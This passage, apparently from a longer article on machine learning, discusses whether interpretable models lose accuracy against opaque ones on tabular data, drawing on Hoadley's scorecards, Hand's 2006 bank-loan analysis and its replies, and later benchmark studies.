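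The theorem also does not guarantee a model that people can use. A model counts as "simple" if it belongs to a smaller class, so it may still be hard to read. Analysts usually cannot verify the theorem's conditions, and finding the model may take too much computing time. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) frames the question more usefully, saying that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect an interpretable one for many noisy tables, but analysts have to search to find out whether one exists for a particular table.

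Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported an early successful search in his reply to Breiman's 2001 essay. His scorecards performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 variables, and one of them slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed the result as an exception, while Rudin considers such results the norm. The 2025 results from TabArena support Rudin's view, since the explainable boosting machine was typically within 0.01 of the best single model. However, the foundation models of 2026 have widened the gap.

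### Gains that fade in use

Hand, a statistician, argued in 2006 that even real gains from complex classifiers matter less than they seem. Simple models pick up the largest differences between groups, which leaves later refinements little to add. He tested this on ten randomly chosen data sets, using linear discriminant analysis, an old method that separates groups with weighted sums. He compared its error rate with the lowest published rate and with the rate from putting every case in the largest group:

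share of the gain = (largest-group error − linear error) / (largest-group error − lowest error)

On a set of diabetes data, the linear method reduced the error rate from a baseline of 35.0% to 22.1%, while the best method reduced it to 19.8%. The linear method therefore achieved 12.9 of the possible 15.2 percentage points of improvement, or 85%. That was the lowest share among the ten data sets, and the highest was 100%.

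This measure can make a large difference look small. On data about image segments, the linear method achieved 91% of the gain but made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Hand acknowledges this but argues that an advantage of a few percentage points can easily disappear once a model is in use.

His main example is a British bank's two-year personal loans from the 1990s. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. That was about when the bank could first have used either model, because it had to wait two years to learn whether the first 5,000 customers would repay. By then, the details of customers' behaviour that had given the tree its advantage had changed.

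A lender may also change its definition of default, for example from three months of missed payments to four. And it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, who differ from those it will have to judge in future.

The bank example is persuasive about lending, but it concerns one bank and a single tree, not a forest or a neural network. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, answered that new methods can be important progress even if their developers oversell them. He gave the example of reading zip codes. Hand accepted this example in *Rejoinder* and added that handwriting presumably changes little over time. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, agreed that simple rules deserve serious consideration but pointed out an exception to Hand's argument. Analysts can compare classifiers even when they do not know what share of future cases will fall in each class or how serious each kind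 of mistake will be, so these uncertainties do not make every small gain irrelevant.

More recent evidence also suggests that an accuracy advantage can persist on data from later periods or new groups. The best foundation model on BeyondArena was far ahead of the linear model, and some of the benchmark's tests use such data. Most use randomly split data, however, so the overall result does not show how much of the lead remains when the period or group changes.

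### Predicting the gap in advance

A 2022 study in the *Journal of Big Data* tried to predict the accuracy gap from a few simple measurements of the data. Across 90 tabular data sets, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 69%, usually by a small margin but occasionally by a very large one. On a few data sets, the interpretable model was far ahead.

The size of these gaps depends on a strict definition of "interpretable". The researchers allowed at most seven nodes, rules or weights, which excluded even a regression with eight variables, and they did not include additive models. They also picked the best model of each type by its results on the test data, which favours the opaque models because there were more of them to choose from.

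The gap tended to be larger where a straight boundary separated the classes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. Both results fit the explanations above. The study's closing advice to try opaque models when noise is high and the data need complex modelling fits its findings less well. On the data sets where the opaque model was more accurate, training a small model to imitate its predictions narrowed the gap somewhat.

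A trait associated with the gap on 90 data sets may not predict it on a new one, and the researchers did not test whether it does. Billa and colleagues ran such a test, but for the choice between interpretable methods. They compared 16 of these methods on 216 data sets, 79 of which were classification problems. They then trained a random forest to predict how far one method would beat another on data sets it had not seen. Its inputs were traits of the data sets, such as size, class balance and the overlap between classes.

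This worked for most pairs of methods when the outcome was a number. For classification, the predictions were rarely better than assuming the average difference. The methods had no stable ranking there either. Explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent within each class, was behind, but the rest overlapped. The study included no black boxes, so it does not measure the gap between readable and opaque models. But if these traits cannot predict which of two readable models will do better, they are unlikely to reliably predict how a readable model will compare with an opaque one.

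Fitting several models and comparing them is more reliable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running many standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, there may be a simple model of similar accuracy worth searching for. If logistic regression is less accurate, as it was for blood clots, the analyst should try adding curved effects and interactions between pairs of variables before concluding that a black box is necessary.
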